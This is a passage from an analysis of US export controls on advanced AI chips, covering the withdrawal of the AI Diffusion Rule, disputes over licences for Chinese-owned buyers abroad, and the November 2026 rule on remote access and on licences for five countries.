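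The requirement to keep at least half of computing power in the United States might not have changed much, judging by Microsoft's plans. The company planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in a single year, more than half of it in the United States, and expected a solid majority of its computing power to stay there. Brookings predicted that the 25% limit on computing power outside the trusted group would "dramatically shrink" the market for American chips, but that would happen only if companies would otherwise have put well over 25% of their computing power there. The 7% limit for any single country was more likely to matter, because demand outside the trusted group was concentrated in a few countries.

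One of those places was the Gulf, where the US and the UAE announced a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, two days after BIS announced the withdrawal. Ignoring cooling, 5 gigawatts could power about 4 million H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a nationally validated company about 320,000 in one country by 2027. Filling the campus would have required a dozen such companies at their full allowance, or several large American cloud companies each using much of its 7% allowance there. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so filling the campus with them would have used up the allowances even faster.

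In return, the UAE agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own and to strengthen its protections against diversion. Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025) reports that Smith wanted the administration to expand or copy the deal instead of writing new restrictions.

Withdrawing the rule removed the quantity limits but left in place the older licensing requirement for most of the Middle East, including the Gulf states, so the administration could decide case by case. In November 2025 Commerce authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, far fewer than a 5-gigawatt campus would hold. By April 2026 BIS, whose tasks included vetting Nvidia's exports to the Middle East, was struggling with the workload. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's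 AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) describes licensing delays, departing staff and a lack of policy direction at the agency.

The rule's supporters were therefore right to expect a shift toward large clusters abroad. Once the caps were gone, the US government backed a cluster in the UAE much larger than the rule was designed to allow. Whether this was a mistake depends on how well the UAE protects the chips and how much of the campus is built. However, the delays at BIS support the rule's critics, because an agency that had trouble licensing a few large deals would have found it harder to run a worldwide system of licences, caps and validated companies.

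### The licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries

The clearest reported side effect of the withdrawal involved an older control, the November 2023 licence requirement for companies with a headquarters or parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Under this requirement, a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, needed a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips. BIS placed the requirement in § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, among the controls on particular end users.

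The AI Diffusion Rule then required a licence for the top class of chips everywhere, which made a separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad largely redundant. For that class, BIS moved the separate requirement into § 742.6, the section with the new worldwide requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it did not say what would happen to the older requirement that was now part of that rule.

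On Friday 29 May 2026, an unsigned paper titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. It argued that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had been free for a year to buy the chips. BIS responded that Sunday with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), in which it said it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. It reasoned that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the policy of non-enforcement covered only sales to companies with no headquarters or parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In June, BIS added in an FAQ that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

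Officials disagreed about this account. Hawkins reported in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (Bloomberg, June 2026) that some officials believed BIS's decisions had made such shipments legal until the Sunday notice. A BIS official insisted that there had never been a loophole and that any unlicensed sale had broken the law.

BIS has the better legal argument. The text of § 742.6 stayed in force, so an exporter who shipped without a licence was still breaking it, whatever BIS had said about enforcement. Under the opposite reading, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia would, oddly, have needed a licence for the next class of chips but not for the most powerful class, because BIS had moved the requirement only for the most powerful. In 2025 Morrison Foerster told clients in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*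 that the older chip controls had not changed. Hawkins reports that some firms went on applying for licences to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia.

An exporter could still have reached the other conclusion in good faith. Kessler's May 2025 instruction to enforcement staff made no exception for any part of the rule. A year passed before BIS described it as a decision not to enforce the rule's "new compliance requirements". The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote of industry-wide confusion that might have led to accidental violations. The unsigned paper claimed, without evidence, that BIS had confirmed in writing to one company in spring 2026 that the company needed no licence. The BIS official told Hawkins this was false. When asked about any other written confirmation, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

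### How many chips went through?

On the day of the guidance, Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters quoted one unnamed chip-industry source with deep knowledge of the supply chain, who estimated that hundreds of thousands of the chips had been exported. If correct, that estimate would exceed the median estimate for all chips smuggled into China in 2024. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, also thought Chinese companies had very likely bought the chips in large numbers.

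Hawkins found it unclear whether any such sales had happened. Nvidia could not have made them directly, because Commerce had imposed a separate licence requirement on it by letter. The companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers, which is how most customers buy them, might have done so, but Nvidia said these partners had always acted as if no loophole existed. FDD treated the guidance as an admission that sales had taken place and pointed to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia. But the region was also having a data-centre boom, which would have raised orders anyway.

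One detail of the guidance does suggest that BIS thought some chips might have been delivered. BIS told genuine data-centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing chips. Few operators would have needed this assurance if nobody had bought chips without the necessary licence. BIS was also more lenient here than with users of Huawei's Ascend chips, whom it had warned about possible prison sentences. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) notes that BIS did not define which operators counted as genuine. The assurance is only weak evidence, though, and the figure of hundreds of thousands is one person's estimate with no published method.

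### The problem with the chip factories

The guidance left a related problem unsolved. In January 2025, BIS had also issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, after TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, unknowingly produced large numbers of processors for Huawei through an intermediary. Under this rule, a factory must presume that an advanced chip belongs to the top controlled class, 3A090.a, unless the factory can show otherwise or BIS trusts the designer.

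The presumption only classifies a chip. Whether the factory then needs a licence depends on the chip's class and destination, and for most of the world the licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* had described the two rules as working together. With the AI Diffusion Rule unenforced, a factory could arguably ship advanced chips to a little-known designer in Singapore without a licence, even if it had made none of the checks.

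BIS's answer about Chinese subsidiaries does not fully solve this. The factory rules matter most for front companies, which exist to hide their Chinese parents, so a requirement that depends on knowing the parent is least useful there. BIS also denied that this was a loophole. Warren was not satisfied. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July, she noted that BIS had first posted its June answers under a filename referring to the foundry rule, then changed the name. The answers did not mention the rule.

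### The decision and the method

Withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule did not have to cause either problem. BIS needed only a few paragraphs in May 2026 to say that the 2023 requirement still applied, and could have put them in the original press release. It could also have published a short regulation that suspended the caps and moved the older requirement back to § 744.23. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, supported the decision to stop enforcing the rule because of the risk it posed to American exports, but criticised the announcement for creating ambiguity about the factories. Those views are consistent, and the evidence supports his criticism of the announcement more clearly than his support for ending enforcement.

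The lack of a replacement made matters worse. According to Hawkins, the administration twice drafted rules that would have removed both problems, but published neither. In early 2026, a company trying to follow the law had to work from a regulation that BIS said it was not enforcing and a press release that did not specify which parts of the regulation still applied.

Withdrawing the rule did cause some of the problem. Under a worldwide licence requirement, sellers would have had to apply to BIS, or at least notify it, before sending large numbers of chips to a new company in Malaysia. Without that requirement, sellers who believed they needed no licence did not apply, and in June 2026 officials were still trying to find out whether any of the disputed sales had taken place.

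## What replaced the rule?

BIS published the replacement on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after promising one. The new rule repeals the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. It adds a licence requirement for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and another for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

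### The steps in between

The administration's first new measure after the withdrawal was the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. Groups of American companies propose packages of chips, cloud services and models for foreign buyers, and the government helps to finance and promote them. The packages still have to comply with the EAR, so the programme did not settle which sales needed a licence.

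In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H100's, and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, but the newer B200 does not, because its TPP is about 36,000. The rule limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what US customers receive for domestic use. The Chinese buyer must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

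That last condition applied only to chips shipped under the new policy. Chinese companies could still rent better chips abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the hardware. The institute also thought the H200 policy would be hard to enforce.

In March 2026 news organisations reported that the administration had drafted a rule requiring licences worldwide. The Commerce Department denied that it was reviving the AI Diffusion Rule, and withdrew the draft the same month. By August the administration was preparing a narrower version. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called it a "cut-down AI diffusion rule".

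The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the final text on 16 November, during an inquiry into whether Nvidia chips sold to the data-centre company Megaspeed had been diverted to China. The inquiry has produced no finding of wrongdoing against either company. BIS did not write the rule; its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes it to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

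### How BIS came to control rented chips

For years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Malaysia, for example, does not receive the chip and need not receive any controlled software.

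According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), many people saw this as a gap in BIS's powers, and that view helped the Remote Access Security Act pass the House of Representatives on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS directly regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, told cloud providers to expect closer scrutiny of foreign users, especially those with possible ties to China.

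The November 2026 rule works without the bill, because it regulates the supply of the chips and not the renting. Under § 744.24, a new section of the EAR set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will serve a particular kind of data centre. It is one that gives a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. (The text has "Super Intelligence" where older rules had "artificial intelligence", because of a presidential order.)

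The restrictions depend on where the customer, or its parent, has its headquarters, and the data centre can be in any country. Some early coverage got this wrong. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), for example, placed the affected data centres in countries under a US arms embargo.

BIS again treats a change in the use of chips already in a data centre as a transfer. Suppose a Norwegian data centre starts renting to a Chinese company two years after installing its servers. The operator now needs a licence, even though the servers haven't moved. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even if the operator took no part in the original export. The firm adds that companies cannot rely on the usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of American content.

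The new section does not obviously cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because a sale between two American companies inside the United States is not an export, and an "in-country transfer" by definition takes place within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would be a firmer basis for controlling such rentals.

### How much computing power is "significant"?

The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP. With H100s at about 15,800 each, that is

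12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. They would draw a little under one megawatt before cooling, a tenth of the size at which BIS had asked for extra scrutiny of data centres in May 2025. With B200s, about 330 chips would be enough.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of frontier AI. Running at 40% of their theoretical peak, the chips would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the point at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. BIS evidently wants to stop the largest training runs and also to limit the running of advanced models, which it says could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

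Selat Cloud, the invented Malaysian company from the discussion of red flags, wanted 10,000 H100s and hoped to rent some of them to a Chinese AI company. Under the 2025 policy statement, the supplier needed a licence only if it knew of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. Now the purpose hardly matters, and a manufacturer that knows Selat plans to rent 1,000 of its chips to the Chinese company, providing 15.8 million TPP, needs a licence to supply the data centre. Selat would reach the threshold by renting out less than 8% of its chips.

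A second invented operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s at its Oslo site and another 500 at its Bergen site. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. But BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The operator therefore needs a licence only if it runs Oslo and Bergen that way, which brings the total to 15.8 million. The firm suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power for such customers separate from the rest.

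If the 500 chips in Oslo and the 500 in Bergen went to two unrelated Chinese companies, it is unclear whether they would count together toward the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as computing power provided to "companies", while Wiley writes of power provided to "an entity". A cautious operator would add the two together.

Even with better definitions, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for 7,000 in all, without any operator reaching the threshold. It would struggle to train one large model across ten separate sites, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data. Serving a finished model to users is much easier to split across sites. The control is therefore probably more effective against large training runs than against serving models, although BIS wants to restrict both.

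BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those used by online retailers and social media companies, because it thinks they do not pose the same threat. If the Oslo operator's customer is a Chinese retailer that uses the chips only to rank products, the operator needs no licence under § 744.24, however many chips the retailer uses. But the customer could later train a language model on the same chips, so to rely on the exemption safely, the operator would have to know what the customer is running as well as who it is.

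BIS will review licence applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that it applied to many direct exports to China. Its decisions will determine how tight the control is.

### The deadline for existing services

A data centre that was already providing this much computing power to such companies before the rule came out must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) or "face future export restrictions". That is a short time for an agency that was struggling with its licensing workload in April. Some shipments that were already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period.

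BIS's threat is also unusual because it points to future restrictions, rather than just warning that continuing without a licence would be a violation and lead to a fine. Those restrictions matter a great deal to a data centre that will need new American chips in a few years.

Morrison Foerster also objects to the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments to which companies from D:5 countries or Macau had remote access. The firm calls these assertions "significant but contestable". Operators can answer any suggestion that they were already breaking the law by pointing to BIS's earlier position on cloud access and its narrow 2025 policy statement. These gave an operator that rented chips to a Chinese retailer in early 2026 good reason to think this was legal.

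### Licences for five countries

Sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within any of these countries, now generally requires a licence, regardless of who will use them. This is because BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Selat Cloud would need a licence for its servers even if it promised never to serve a Chinese customer.

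Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Japanese competitor doing the same needs one, even though Japan was among the 18 most trusted partners under the AI Diffusion Rule. A security argument for the difference is that Washington can investigate and punish an American company more easily. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in a region where demand is growing fast. The remote-access control in § 744.24 would still apply if the American company rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer.

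The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that the possible consequences include import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system.

The rule also gives chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption in the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. This change and the new licence requirement address much of the problem the withdrawal had left with shipments to little-known designers in Singapore.

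### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The repeal removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and classification 4E091 for model weights. For countries such as Poland, India and Switzerland, this brings the law into line with BIS's practice since May 2025. The older requirements for China, much of the Middle East and other destinations remain, as does the requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad.

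BIS kept the licence exception for advanced compute manufacturing, which lets companies move chips for certain manufacturing purposes without applying for a licence. It also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The new control depends on this piece of the old rule. Without it, BIS could hardly require a licence for a Taiwanese-made chip based on how a Norwegian data centre planned to use the chip.

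| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where the top class of chips needs a licence | Everywhere, with exceptions | Previously restricted destinations and five more countries |
| National caps | Yes, for the middle group | None |
| Companies with the easiest access | Those from the US and 18 partners | In the five countries, those from the US |
| Renting chips to Chinese companies | Indirect limits, through conditions on buyers and data centres | Licence for supplying a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP |
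| Model weights | Licence for the most powerful closed models | No control |

The November 2026 rule mostly fulfils one of Kessler's two promises from May 2025, to keep American technology from adversaries. It is stricter on renting than the old rule, which mainly aimed to stop outsiders from training models above 10^26 operations. But BIS gave up the larger aim of deciding where the biggest clusters could be built. It no longer caps the computing power in a country like the UAE and can limit it only through decisions on individual licences. BIS also did not replace the control on model weights, so the EAR no longer has a specific classification for them, even though they can be copied in hours and 95 servers in Oslo can need a licence.

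The new rule legally replaces the old one but only partly replaces its substance. For trusted countries outside the five, the main change is that the old policy no longer applies. The American AI Exports Program offers them help with buying but does not guarantee supply.

### Reactions

Congressman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "an important step" against loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). He had criticised the 2025 announcement for its ambiguity.

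Singapore's response was polite and defensive. Its trade and digital ministries were studying the details and talking to affected companies and US authorities, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). A government spokesperson told the press that Singapore was "a trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies that used their association with it to get around other countries' laws, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026). Singapore did not accept or dispute BIS's judgement about the risk of diversion in either statement.

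American companies can keep building data centres in Southeast Asia without a licence for the destination, and others can apply for one. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) therefore seems to overstate the risk in saying that the crackdown could "snuff out" the region's data-centre boom. The operators most at risk are local ones whose business depends on Chinese tenants.

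Malaysia probably has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and analysts warn that tighter scrutiny could slow the sector. The government has said that data centres must follow the US rules, but it has had difficulty identifying who buys the chips, which makes compliance hard for it to check. The licence requirement may help a little, because BIS will see a named buyer in each application. However, a hidden Chinese parent will be found only if someone looks for one, and BIS has made data centres, factories and exporters responsible for investigating both direct and indirect ownership.

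Morrison Foerster expects the new rule to have major implications for a broad set of industries. It identifies the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as the main issues for companies to raise with BIS. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the licensing deadline for existing data centres.
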